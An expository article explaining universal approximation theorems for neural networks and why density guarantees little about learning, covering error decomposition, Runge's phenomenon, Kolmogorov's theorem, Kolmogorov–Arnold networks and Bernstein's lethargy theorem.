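# Universal approximation as a weak guarantee for learning

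## What a universal approximation theorem says

A universal approximation theorem shows that, for any continuous function and any margin of error, some member of a given family of functions approximates the function within that margin. The best-known examples concern artificial neural networks, and their classic versions date from 1989. Introductions to machine learning often cite them as the mathematical justification for using neural networks. The theorems show what a network can represent, but not whether it will learn a given function from data.

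### Learning from examples

Suppose a farmer wants to predict the yield of a field from rainfall, temperature and fertiliser. Each past season supplies a pair $(x, y)$, where the input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers (here three) and the output $y$ is the yield. In the general setup that Bottou and Bousquet give in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, the pairs come from a fixed but unknown probability distribution. A loss function $\ell(\hat y, y)$, often the squared difference, measures how bad the prediction $\hat y$ is when the truth is $y$. The learner tries to recover the *target function* $f^*$, which gives the prediction with the smallest average loss for each $x$. The learner has a sample of $n$ pairs and a *model class* $F$ (also called a hypothesis class), which is the set of functions it can output, such as all straight lines or all networks with a hundred units.

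Two averages then matter:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(x),y)], \qquad R_n(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

$R(f)$ is the expected loss over the whole distribution, including future seasons. $R_n(f)$ is the average loss on the sample. Fitting means searching $F$ for the function with the smallest $R_n$. The farmer cares about $R$ but can only compute $R_n$, and most of the difficulty of learning comes from that mismatch.

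### The theorem for one hidden layer

A neural network with one hidden layer computes

$$G(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+\theta_j).$$

Each of the $N$ terms is a hidden unit. It takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a threshold $\theta_j$, and passes the result through a fixed function $\sigma$ of one variable, the activation function. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. Many early results assume that $\sigma$ is sigmoidal, meaning that $\sigma(t)$ tends to 1 as $t \to \infty$ and to 0 as $t \to -\infty$. The logistic function $1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the standard example.

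"Close" needs a definition too. The *uniform norm* measures the distance between two functions by the largest gap between them over all the inputs considered:

$$\|f-g\|=\max_{x\in K}|f(x)-g(x)|,$$

where $K$ is a bounded, closed region of inputs. This is a strict standard, since one bad point anywhere in $K$ counts in full. A class of functions is *dense* in a space of functions if every function in the space has members of the class arbitrarily close to it. The fractions are dense among the real numbers in the same way: no fraction equals $\sqrt2$, but some fraction lies within any distance of it that you care to name.

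At the University of Illinois, Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that the networks $G$, for any continuous sigmoidal $\sigma$, are dense in the continuous functions on the cube $[0,1]^d$. Funahashi (1989), in *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks*, reached the same conclusion independently, for continuous activations that are bounded and increasing. The version with the most quoted title is that of Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*. They dropped continuity of the activation and allowed any "squashing" function, meaning any non-decreasing function that runs from 0 to 1. A *universal approximator* is a model class that is dense in the continuous functions on every bounded, closed region of inputs. (The boundedness is a real restriction: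 outside $K$ the approximating network may do anything whatever.)

By Cybenko's theorem, for every continuous function $f$ on the cube and every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$, there exist a number of units $N$ and weights such that $|G(x)-f(x)|<\varepsilon$ at every $x$ in the cube.

In the theorem, the function $f$ and the tolerance are fixed before $N$ is chosen, so $N$ may depend on both. Cybenko puts no limit on the number of units or on the size of the weights. For ordinary activations, no single $N$ works for every $f$. For example, suppose each unit takes one input and is a pure step, 0 below its threshold and 1 above. A weighted sum of $N$ units then has at most $N+1$ flat pieces. If $f$ swings between 0 and 1 with $N+2$ alternating peaks and troughs, some neighbouring peak and trough must share a flat piece, so the network is off by at least $1/2$ at one of them. Pinkus (1999), in *Approximation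 theory of the MLP model in neural networks*, compares this to polynomials, which are dense in the continuous functions on an interval although the polynomials of any one fixed degree are sparse.

The weights come last, and they also depend on $f$. The theorem takes $f$ as given, so it doesn't cover a learner who has only noisy values of $f$ at, say, forty points.

### Steps and staircases

The theorem is easy to understand for a single input. As the factor $\lambda$ on a sigmoidal unit's weights grows, $\sigma(\lambda(x-a))$ approaches a step at $a$, a fact Cybenko's proof also uses. Steps add up to a staircase, and a staircase with narrow enough treads closely follows any continuous curve.

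In detail, let $f$ be continuous on $[0,1]$, cut the interval into $m$ equal parts, and write $H(t)$ for the step that is 0 for $t<0$ and 1 for $t\ge0$. Set

$$G(x)=f(0)+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[f\big(\tfrac{i}{m}\big)-f\big(\tfrac{i-1}{m}\big)\Big]\,H\big(x-\tfrac{i}{m}\big).$$

Each unit adds the rise of $f$ over one part of the interval, so between $i/m$ and $(i+1)/m$ the sum equals $f(i/m)$. A continuous function on a closed interval cannot change by more than $\varepsilon$ over a short enough distance, so some $m$ brings the error below $\varepsilon$ everywhere. For $f(x)=x^2$, whose slope on the interval never exceeds 2, the error stays below $2/m$, and 200 steps give an accuracy of 0.01. If steep logistic units replace the exact steps, the only new difficulty is in the narrow bands where a unit is partway through its step. The jump there is smaller than $\varepsilon$, so the error at worst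 roughly doubles. Since $\varepsilon$ was arbitrary, the error can still be made as small as desired.

Each weight $\alpha_i$ is the difference between the values of $f$ at two grid points, so whoever builds this network must already know $f$ on a grid fine enough for the desired accuracy.

Functions of several inputs require another step, because a unit $\sigma(w\cdot x+\theta)$ varies only in the direction of $w$ and is constant on planes perpendicular to it. The standard proof first shows that sums of functions $g(a\cdot x)$, each varying along one direction $a$, are dense in the continuous functions of $d$ variables; sines and cosines of $a\cdot x$ are enough. It then approximates each $g$, a function of one variable, with its own staircase.

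Cybenko instead argues by contradiction, without constructing a network. He supposes that the networks are not dense. A standard result of functional analysis then gives a non-zero signed measure (a way of spreading positive and negative weight over the cube) against which every unit integrates to zero. Sharpening the units into steps shows that this measure assigns zero to every half-space, which implies that the measure itself is zero, a contradiction. As Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) note in their textbook *Mathematics of Data Science*, the argument guarantees that an approximating network exists but gives neither its weights nor its number of units.

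### Which activations work

Sigmoids are a special case. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, showed that any continuous, bounded and non-constant activation is enough. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, considered any activation that is bounded on bounded intervals and does not have too many discontinuities. They showed that networks with one hidden layer and such an activation are universal approximators if and only if the activation is not a polynomial.

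One direction is easy to prove. If $\sigma$ is a polynomial of degree $k$, each unit is a polynomial of degree at most $k$ in the inputs, and so is the sum of any number of units. For example, a sum of squaring units has degree at most 2, and every polynomial of degree at most 2 differs from $x^3$ by at least $1/4$ somewhere on $[-1,1]$.

The other direction has a neat proof when $\sigma$ is smooth. Consider the two-unit network

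$$\frac{\sigma((w+h)x+\theta)-\sigma(wx+\theta)}{h}.$$

As $h$ shrinks, the difference quotient tends to the derivative with respect to $w$, which at $w=0$ equals $x\,\sigma'(\theta)$, so networks come arbitrarily close to a multiple of $x$. Taking $k$ derivatives this way gives $x^k\sigma^{(k)}(\theta)$, where $\sigma^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th derivative. Because $\sigma$ is not a polynomial, for each $k$ some threshold $\theta$ makes that derivative non-zero. Networks can therefore approximate every power of $x$, hence every polynomial, and by Weierstrass's theorem polynomials are dense in the continuous functions on an interval. For activations with corners or jumps, Leshno and colleagues first smooth $\sigma$ by averaging shifted copies of it. Because of the factor $1/h$, the output weights grow without limit as the approximation improves, while the units become nearly identical, so these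 networks are impractical to compute with.

The threshold also matters, because without it units with $\sigma=\sin$ produce only odd functions, and no sum of odd functions closely approximates $\cos x$ on $[-1,1]$. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0,t)$, is the most common activation in current networks and meets the condition because it is not a polynomial. The older theorems also extend to it, as Berzal (2026) points out in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, because the difference of two shifted ReLUs is a bounded ramp.

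The number of units means little by itself. Leshno and colleagues remark that, with one input, a single unit with a suitably chosen continuous activation $\sigma$ can approximate every continuous function on every interval. Some countable list of functions comes arbitrarily close to all the others, so one can lay the whole list end to end along the graph of $\sigma$ and use the unit's weight and threshold to pick out the right stretch. With several inputs, a fixed width is no longer enough, and Pinkus notes that a lower bound on the error generally holds whatever the activation.

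Hornik concluded that the layered architecture gives networks the potential to be "universal learning machines", though he added that activation functions would not all perform equally well in particular learning problems. Leshno and colleagues stated at the start that their paper "does not concern learning".

### What the 1989 authors claimed

The theorems answered a worry raised by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons*, which showed that the perceptron, a network with no hidden layer, can represent only a narrow class of functions. For example, a perceptron cannot output 1 at $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ and 0 at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. It computes $\sigma(w\cdot x+\theta)$ with $\sigma$ increasing, so for all four outputs to be on the correct side of $1/2$, $w\cdot x$ must be larger at both of the first two points than at either of the other two. This is impossible because the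 two pairs have the same midpoint, so $w\cdot x$ has the same sum over each pair. Any perceptron is therefore wrong by at least $1/2$ at one of the points. A hidden layer of two step units solves the task, with one unit switching on when $x_1+x_2$ passes $0.5$ and the other, with output weight $-1$, when it passes $1.5$.

Minsky and Papert left open what networks with hidden layers could do. By the late 1980s such networks had a run of practical successes, and Hornik and colleagues opened their paper by asking whether these reflected some fundamental capability or were "merely flukes" due to selective reporting and a lucky choice of problems. An older theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov shows that a fixed number of units can represent any continuous function exactly, but it did not settle the question because it needs a different and unknown activation for each function. Practitioners instead fix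 the activation beforehand and add units until the fit is good enough.

Hornik and colleagues concluded from their theorem that any failure in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relation between input and target. They also concluded that the networks' successes up to then were "not just flukes" and reflected their universal approximation capability.

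The claim about failures is sound as a process of elimination, but "inadequate learning" has to cover problems as different as too little data, an algorithm that stalls, and a network that fits the sample but is wrong between the points. The claim about successes does not follow. Density removes one reason to expect failure, that the class might contain no good approximation. It does not explain how training a particular network, with a fixed number of units and a finite sample, produced a good one, and all the successes in question were of that kind. Bandeira and colleagues write of present-day networks that universal approximation "sheds little light on the success of deep learning".

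Hornik and colleagues wrote in 1989 that their results do not address how many units a given accuracy requires, and they listed the growth of that number with the input dimension as an open problem. Cybenko wrote the same year that he had "focused only on existence" and that he strongly suspected the overwhelming majority of approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". He based this suspicion on the *curse of dimensionality*, the exponential growth of the required model size or sample with the number of input variables.

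### Three sources of error

Bottou and Bousquet offer the cleanest way to see which part of learning the theorem covers. Let $f_F$ be the best function in the class $F$, $f_n$ the function in $F$ with the smallest loss on the sample, and $\tilde f_n$ the function that the training algorithm actually returns. Then, averaging over samples,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[R(\tilde f_n)-R(f^*)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[R(f_F)-R(f^*)]}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[R(f_n)-R(f_F)]}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[R(\tilde f_n)-R(f_n)]}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

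The identity holds because the intermediate terms cancel. *Approximation error* is how much the error of the best model in the class exceeds that of $f^*$. *Estimation error* is the extra error from choosing a model on a finite sample instead of the whole distribution. *Optimisation error* is the extra error from training that does not reach the best fit to the sample. Of the reasons for failure listed in 1989, too few hidden units causes approximation error, and "inadequate learning" covers both estimation and optimisation error. A relation that is not deterministic contributes to $R(f^*)$, the loss that even the target function incurs, which the left-hand side subtracts.

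Density concerns only the approximation error. With squared loss, the excess loss $R(f)-R(f^*)$ equals the average of $(f(x)-f^*(x))^2$, so a network within $\varepsilon$ of a continuous $f^*$ in the uniform norm has excess loss at most $\varepsilon^2$. The approximation error of $F_N$, the class of networks with at most $N$ units, therefore tends to zero as $N$ increases. For any particular $N$ this error is generally positive, and density does not determine its size. Over the union of all the $F_N$, which has no bound on width, the approximation error is zero, but usually no single network attains zero excess loss.

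That unbounded class is a poor one to fit. Bottou and Bousquet observe that larger families lower the approximation error and raise the estimation error. For classes that are linear in $p$ parameters, they bound the estimation error by a constant times $\sqrt{p/n}$, which is useful only while $p$ is small compared with $n$. Another theorem in the paper by Hornik and colleagues shows that a network with $n$ hidden units can match any values at $n$ distinct points. If the width is unlimited, then for every sample with distinct inputs, even one whose outputs are pure noise, some network brings $R_n$ to zero, so reaching zero gives no information about $R$. Optimisation error is a separate problem, because knowing that good weights exist does not provide a procedure for finding them.

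The *approximation rate* is how fast the approximation error falls as the model grows. The *sample complexity* is the number of examples needed to bring the estimation error down to a given level with a given probability. It often depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of points on which the class can produce every pattern of yes/no labels. Perceptrons with two inputs have a VC dimension of three, and the square above shows one set of four points on which they cannot produce every pattern. A learning method is *consistent* if its error tends to the best possible as the sample grows without limit. Hornik and colleagues expected to obtain consistency from density by letting the number of hidden units grow with the sample at a controlled rate. When many functions fit the sample equally well, a learner's *inductive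 bias* is whatever makes it prefer some of them to others.

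## How many model classes are dense

Almost every flexible family of functions used to fit data is dense, and most of these families are older than neural networks. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials are dense in the continuous functions on an interval. Hutter's *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory* sketches a short proof. It subtracts a linear function from $f$ so that the result is zero at both ends of $[0,1]$, then replaces each value with a weighted average of nearby values, with weights proportional to $(1-t^2)^n$ at distance $t$. The averaged function is a polynomial because the weights are polynomial. As $n$ grows, the weights concentrate near $t=0$, so the average approaches the function being averaged. Adding the linear function back gives a polynomial close to $f$.

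A generalisation, the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, covers many other families. Take a family of continuous functions on a bounded, closed region that contains the constants, and suppose that sums, multiples and products of members are again members. The family is dense if and only if, for any two different points, some member takes different values at them. With that theorem, each dense class needs only a line or two:

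- **Polynomials in several variables.** Products of polynomials are polynomials, and two different points differ in some coordinate $x_j$, which is itself a polynomial.
- **Fourier sums.** A product of two cosines is a sum of cosines, $\cos a\cos b=\tfrac12\cos(a-b)+\tfrac12\cos(a+b)$, and the same goes for sines, so finite sums are closed under multiplication. (The region has to be shorter than a full period.)
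- **Gaussian-kernel machines.** These output weighted sums of bumps $e^{-|x-c|^2/2s^2}$ with centres $c$. Each bump is a constant times $e^{-|x|^2/2s^2}$ times $e^{c\cdot x/s^2}$. The last factors are closed under multiplication, so their sums are dense, and multiplying everything by one fixed positive function does no harm.
- **Lookup tables on ever finer grids.** Cut the region into cells so small that $f$ varies by less than $\varepsilon$ within each, and store one value per cell.
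- **Decision trees.** A tree of questions of the form "is $x_j$ greater than $t$?" can cut out the same cells.

Tables and trees are discontinuous at the edges of their cells, but they still come within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ at every point.

### Classes that fail

The simplest model classes that fail to be dense have a cap on their complexity. For example, every straight line differs from $x^2$ by at least $1/2$ somewhere on $[-1,1]$. Adding a fixed set of hand-picked features to a linear model raises the cap but does not remove it. If the model is a weighted sum of $K$ fixed functions, its values at any $K+1$ distinct points lie in a subspace of dimension at most $K$ within a $(K+1)$-dimensional space. Some pattern of values therefore lies outside that subspace, and every model in the class differs from a continuous function with that pattern by at least some fixed positive amount.

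Networks with a polynomial activation are not dense at any fixed depth, even with unlimited width. If the activation has degree $k$, then $L$ hidden layers produce polynomials of degree at most $k^L$. With one input, for example, three hidden layers of squaring units produce polynomials of degree at most 8. A function that alternates between $1$ and $-1$ at ten successive points changes sign nine times, which no polynomial of degree at most 8 can do, so every such network is off by at least 1 at one of the ten points. Squaring networks of unlimited depth are dense. Squaring units can multiply, since $xy=\tfrac14[(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2]$, so a deep enough network can compute any polynomial.

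Given how short the list of failures is, some theorists have little patience with density as an explanation of deep learning. Parhi (2026), in *A Function-Space Tour of Data Science*, called that explanation "meaningless", on the ground that any reasonable parametric family has the property. *Surprising Properties of Two-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, a post on a website of the University of California, San Diego, where Parhi also works, describes universal approximation as "a rather boring result". In Edinburgh, Tang (2026), in *Machine Learning*, made the point more mildly to students: polynomials, decision trees and Gaussian mixtures are universal too, so universality does not explain what is special about networks. As an argument about explanation this seems right. Networks beat polynomial regression at recognising images, and a property that both have can't be the reason. (Density may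 still serve to rule out an architecture that lacks it.)

### Dense classes with almost nothing to adjust

The dense classes described so far have no limit on the number of terms, cells or units, but some unusual constructions are dense even when that number is fixed.

The oldest example is a universal Taylor series, the first of which Michael Fekete found before 1914, according to *Universal Taylor Series in several variables depending on parameters* (2020). It is a power series $a_1x+a_2x^2+\dots$ with fixed real coefficients whose partial sums come arbitrarily close, uniformly on $[-1,1]$, to every continuous function that is zero at 0. Fitting data with these partial sums means choosing one whole number, the degree at which to stop.

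To build such a series, list all polynomials with rational coefficients and no constant term. There are countably many, and they are dense in the continuous functions that vanish at 0. Suppose the series so far is a polynomial $S$ that ends at the power $m$, and the next polynomial on the list is $p$. The next block of terms has to approximate $p-S$ using only powers above $m$. This is possible because high powers can imitate low ones. The polynomial

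$$x\,\big[1-(1-x^2)^N\big]^j$$

contains no power below $x^{2j+1}$, yet for large $N$ it is close to $x$ on the whole interval, because $(1-x^2)^N$ is tiny except near 0, where $x$ itself is tiny. Putting this expression in place of $x$ throughout $p-S$ gives the required block. The partial sums head for one function after another, so the series itself converges nowhere except at 0.

Neural networks have a similar construction. Vitaly Maiorov and Allan Pinkus proved in 1999 that there is a smooth, strictly increasing sigmoidal activation with which a network with two hidden layers of fixed width approximates every continuous function of $d$ inputs to any accuracy. Only the weights and thresholds change with the function and the tolerance. A single hidden layer of fixed width is not enough once there are several inputs. Ismailov (2024), in *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and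 UAT in neural network literature*, complains that textbooks and papers often overlook that a network of fixed size can be enough, and tie greater accuracy to a larger network.

Maiorov and Pinkus's proof uses the activation described earlier, whose graph contains a dense list of one-variable functions. Keeping the activation increasing takes some extra units. The proof also uses Kolmogorov's theorem, which builds every continuous function of $d$ variables from a fixed number of one-variable functions and additions. Replacing those one-variable functions with units gives a network whose size does not depend on the accuracy. Maiorov and Pinkus did not propose that anyone compute their activation. According to *On the approximation by single hidden layer feedforward neural networks* (2017), the network's parameters were difficult to compute in a later, more explicit version, even for fairly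 simple functions.

For $d$ inputs, Maiorov and Pinkus gave the size of such a network as $9d+3$ hidden units, and Ismailov gave $3d+2$. *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (Cheng, Wang and Wang, 2026) points out that these figures count only one of many separate first layers, and that the true number grows like $d^2$. For ten inputs, Ismailov's formula contains 242 distinct units rather than 32. The paper also shows that $d+1$ hidden units are enough, and that no network with $d$ or fewer is, at any depth and with any locally integrable activation.

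Their network works as a lookup table. Each of the $d$ first-layer units rounds one input down to a grid line. With a grid of spacing $1/3$ and the input $(0.3, 0.8)$, the two units give grid positions 0 and 2, and the weighted sum $0+4\cdot2=8$ is the address of the cell. The single second-layer unit adds this address to one very large integer, which encodes the values of $f$ in all the cells in its digits. The unit's activation is a piecewise-constant function whose graph lists the digits of every integer in every base, so the unit outputs digit number 8. An activation made only from the floor and exponential functions also works, with $d+3$ units.

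This network does not save storage. For functions with a fixed bound on their slope, Cheng and colleagues show that a version that stores differences between neighbouring cells needs a number of bits proportional to $\varepsilon^{-d}$ in the worst case, almost all of them in that one integer. No encoding can do better by more than a constant factor, because telling the functions apart at accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes that many bits. An ordinary network spreads the same information over many weights of moderate precision.

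Hutter explains why activations with every polynomial stitched into them are also bad for learning. A slightly better fit may be at a threshold far away along the graph, with unrelated polynomials in between. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, so it would have to go a long way through bad approximations to get there.

### One parameter and any labels

Parameter counts are misleading in a simpler case too. The rule that labels a number $x$ by the sign of $\sin(ax)$ has one parameter, $a$, but it can produce any pattern of plus and minus labels on any finite number of the points $0.1$, $0.01$, $0.001$ and so on. For the labels $+,-,+$ on the first three points, take $a=101\pi$. Then $ax$ equals $10.1\pi$, $1.01\pi$ and $0.101\pi$, and the sines are positive, negative and positive.

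The general recipe is

$$a=\pi\Big(1+\sum_{i\,:\,\text{label }i\text{ is }-}10^{i}\Big).$$

At the point $10^{-j}$, terms with $i>j$ contribute whole multiples of $10\pi$, which do not affect the sine. The term with $i=j$, if present, contributes exactly $\pi$ and flips the sign. The remaining terms add up to a small positive fraction of $\pi$. The rule therefore has infinite VC dimension, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses it to warn against judging capacity by the number of parameters.

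The family is not dense. Its outputs are only $-1$, $0$ and $1$, so it misses the constant function $1/2$ by at least $1/2$ everywhere. It also can't fit all labels on all points, contrary to the claim in *Surprising Properties of Two-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. For example, $x$ and $-x$ always get opposite signs. The labels $+,+,-,+$ are also impossible on the points 1, 2, 3, 4. The first three labels force $a$ to lie between $\pi/3$ and $\pi/2$, up to multiples of $2\pi$, so $4a$ lies between $4\pi/3$ and $2\pi$, where the sine is negative.

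The sine rule shows that a real number can hold any amount of data. To label $n$ of those points, $a$ needs about $n$ decimal digits. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019) uses this fact to construct a smooth function of one real parameter that can reproduce any image, sound or time series to any precision. The parameter is as long as the data, and nothing in the construction makes the function sensible at points outside the data.

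### A dense class with a bad procedure

A dense class can still give terrible results if the method for choosing a member is bad. Polynomial interpolation is the classic example. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most $n$ passes through any $n+1$ points with distinct inputs, but as the number of points grows, these polynomials may not converge to the function the points came from.

Carl Runge showed in 1901 that they need not. His example, in its usual form, is $f(x)=1/(1+25x^2)$ on $[-1,1]$, a smooth bump with nothing strange about it. Interpolating at equally spaced points gives these largest errors:

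| Degree | Equally spaced points | Chebyshev points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 60 | 0.015 |

At degree 10 and $x=0.94$ the function is about $0.04$ and the polynomial about $1.96$. By degree 20 the polynomial's error reaches 60, though the function never exceeds 1. The right-hand column uses Chebyshev points, which are denser near the ends of the interval. Both columns use the same class, the same number of coefficients and noise-free data, so the difference comes entirely from where the function was sampled.

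Polynomial interpolation of degree 20 at equally spaced points can also magnify noise in the data by a factor of about 11,000, compared with about 3 for Chebyshev points.

Georg Faber proved in 1914 that for any scheme fixed in advance, meaning a rule that prescribes $n+1$ points for each degree $n$, there is a continuous function whose interpolating polynomials do not converge to it uniformly. For every scheme, the magnification factor grows without limit, at least as fast as the logarithm of the degree. A general theorem of functional analysis shows that such a function exists whenever this factor is unbounded.

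Faber's theorem is less of a problem in practice than it sounds. Interpolation at Chebyshev points converges for every function with a bounded slope and fails only for rough functions. The theorem also applies only to interpolation. In 1912 Sergei Bernstein gave a formula that uses the values of $f$ at equally spaced points to produce polynomials that converge to $f$ for every continuous $f$. His polynomials average the data instead of passing through them (much as in the proof of Weierstrass's theorem above), and they converge slowly. Weierstrass's theorem guarantees that good polynomial approximations exist, but it doesn't show whether to use Runge's procedure or Bernstein's to find them.

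### Kolmogorov's theorem and its relevance

If density is such a weak property, exact representation might seem to be worth more. Andrey Kolmogorov proved in 1957 that every continuous function on the cube $[0,1]^d$, for $d\ge2$, has the form

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_d)=\sum_{q=1}^{2d+1}\Phi_q\Big(\sum_{p=1}^{d}\varphi_{q,p}(x_p)\Big),$$

where all the functions on the right are continuous functions of one variable. The inner functions $\varphi_{q,p}$ are the same for every $f$, and only the outer functions $\Phi_q$ depend on it. The identity for $xy$ above is a tame instance, with the outer functions $t^2/4$ and $-t^2/4$ applied to $x+y$ and $x-y$. The formula looks like a network with two hidden layers, and in the late 1980s Robert Hecht-Nielsen and others presented it as a theorem about neural networks.

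In a 1989 paper subtitled *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Irrelevant*, Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio objected to using the theorem to explain what neural networks can represent. The theorem's inner functions are highly irregular. This is unavoidable, since Anatoli Vitushkin had shown that some smooth functions have no such representation by smooth one-variable functions. The outer functions depend on $f$, have no fixed parametric form, and may be as hard to learn as $f$ itself.

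Věra Kůrková replied in 1991 with *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*. She argued that if the representation need not be exact, sums of sigmoidal units can approximate the one-variable functions. The result is an ordinary network with two hidden layers and an estimate of how many units it needs. Her argument is sound, but it establishes density, which Cybenko and others had already proved for a single hidden layer. It does not answer the complaint that the difficulty of $f$ has moved into the outer functions.

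A later extension of the theorem strengthens that complaint. Ismailov notes that the formula also holds for discontinuous functions, even unbounded ones, with a single outer function. Every function on the cube, even one whose values are random, therefore has an exact representation with $2d+1$ outer terms, so having such a representation doesn't mean that a function is simple.

### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

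The dispute revived in 2024, when Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and colleagues introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs). In an ordinary network, each connection has a weight and each unit applies a fixed activation function. In a KAN, each connection has its own adjustable one-variable function, usually a spline (a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces), and the units only add. Liu and colleagues allowed more than Kolmogorov's two layers and assumed that the target has a representation with smooth one-variable functions. Under that assumption, the approximation error falls at a rate whose exponent does not depend on the number of inputs. They presented this as beating the curse of dimensionality.

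The favourable rates for KANs depend mostly on the assumed structure of the target. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, prove that for the general class of functions with bounded derivatives up to a given order, the number of coefficients a spline KAN needs grows at least exponentially with the number of inputs. They rewrite any such KAN exactly as an ordinary network whose activation is a power of the ReLU and whose parameter count is at most a constant times the square of the KAN's, so known lower bounds for ordinary networks carry over. They also recall that, years before KANs, ordinary networks had favourable rates when their connections matched the structure of a target built from functions of few variables.

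KANs and ordinary networks are both dense, so any practical advantage must come from something else. In an early test, *KAN or MLP*, Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) traced most of the KANs' advantage to their spline activations. They compared the two at equal numbers of parameters and of arithmetic operations. With equal parameters, the KANs did better on seven of eight tasks of fitting symbolic formulas, while the ordinary networks generally did better on tabular data, images, audio and text. When they gave the ordinary networks spline activations, these matched or beat the KANs on the formulas too.

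Later comparisons disagree about whether KANs or ordinary networks perform better. KANs do best where the target is made of functions of one input at a time. In *Kolmogorov Arnold Networks and Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026), the mean squared error on the task of cubing a number was 15 for the KAN and 2,600 for the ordinary network. Cubing is an easy target, so the gap probably reflects a badly fitted ordinary network more than any limit on what such networks can represent. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) found that the KAN had higher test accuracy on nine of twelve classification data sets. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the ordinary network was slightly but consistently more accurate, while the KAN was much smaller and trained faster.

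Ni and colleagues built target functions as sums of components $\varphi(v\cdot x)$ and varied how many inputs each component used. When $\varphi$ was the square function and the parameter budget was moderate, KANs clearly outperformed ordinary networks if each component used a single input. Once the components mixed several inputs, this advantage shrank sharply, and at the tightest budgets ordinary networks generally did better. With up to 500,000 parameters, ordinary networks reached 98.6% test accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, and KANs reached 97.3%. With random labels, ordinary networks fitted 100% of the training set and KANs 19.4%. These KANs had only spline connections, without the smooth term that the usual software adds, so the results may somewhat understate how well KANs perform in practice.

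In *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark*, Hashimoto, Murata and Ogiwara (2026) attribute much of the remaining disagreement to tuning. They trained more than a thousand networks to find minimum-energy states of a nuclear physics model for which accurate reference energies exist. With default settings, the KANs looked far better than ordinary networks, but most of the gap disappeared once the ordinary networks had a well-chosen activation function and learning rate. The KANs still needed fewer parameters and were more reliable for a fixed number of training passes, but for a fixed amount of computing time the tuned ordinary networks did at least as well.

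## How large the approximating model must be

Density alone does not limit how fast the number of units $N$ must grow as the tolerance shrinks. Sergei Bernstein proved the corresponding fact for polynomials in 1938, a result now called the lethargy theorem.

### Arbitrarily slow approximation

Let $E_n(f)$ be the distance, in the uniform norm, from a continuous function $f$ to the nearest polynomial of degree at most $n$. By Weierstrass's theorem, $E_n(f)$ tends to zero as $n$ grows. By Bernstein's theorem, as Aksoy states it in *Extensions of Bernstein's Lethargy Theorem* (2018), for any non-increasing sequence of positive numbers $d_1, d_2, \dots$ that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a continuous function $f$ with $E_n(f)=d_n$ for every $n$.

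An explicit function shows how this can happen. The Chebyshev polynomial $T_m$ has degree $m$ and satisfies $T_m(\cos\theta)=\cos m\theta$, so it swings between $-1$ and $1$ on the interval $[-1,1]$. Let

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{T_{3^k}(x)}{k(k+1)}.$$

The terms after $k=n$ add up to at most $1/(n+1)$, so the partial sum up to $k=n$ is a polynomial of degree $3^n$ with error $1/(n+1)$. No polynomial of degree below $3^{n+1}$ does better. At the $3^{n+1}+1$ points $\cos(j\pi/3^{n+1})$, every omitted $T_{3^k}$ equals $1$ for even $j$ and $-1$ for odd $j$, so the error alternates between $1/(n+1)$ and $-1/(n+1)$. If a polynomial of degree below $3^{n+1}$ had a smaller error, its difference from the partial sum would change sign $3^{n+1}$ times, which is more than its degree allows. An error of 0.01 therefore requires degree $3^{99}$, which has 48 digits. Choosing other coefficients can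 make the error fall even more slowly.

*Subspace Condition for Bernstein's Lethargy Theorem* (2016) gives the theorem for any nested sequence of finite-dimensional linear spaces, which covers linear models with a growing list of fixed features. Networks need a separate argument because those with $N$ units do not form a linear space (the sum of two of them may need $2N$ units). *Negative results for approximation using single layer and multilayer feedforward neural networks* (Almira, Lopez-de-Teruel and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for any continuous activation, at least two inputs and any sequence $\varepsilon_N$ that tends to zero, there is a continuous target that, for every $N$, is at least $\varepsilon_N$ away from every network with one hidden layer of $N$ units. The proof works for sums of $N$ arbitrary functions that each vary along one direction, so choosing a different activation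 does not help.

With one input, though, a single unit with the specially built activation described earlier is enough to approximate any continuous function on an interval, and *A single hidden layer feedforward network with only one neuron* (2016) gives a constructive proof. The two-layer networks of fixed size described earlier also rule out a lethargy theorem that covers deeper networks with every activation. But Almira and colleagues proved lethargy at any depth for ReLU and other activations made of finitely many polynomial pieces. For any schedule of depths and widths fixed in advance, however fast it grows, the errors for some continuous target fall as slowly as one likes. This happens because, along any straight line, such a network is a chain of polynomial pieces, and its depth and width limit the number and degree of the pieces.

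The targets in these theorems are extremely jagged, and nobody expects to meet them in practice. They matter because they show that continuity alone guarantees no approximation rate, so a useful rate requires a further assumption about the target.

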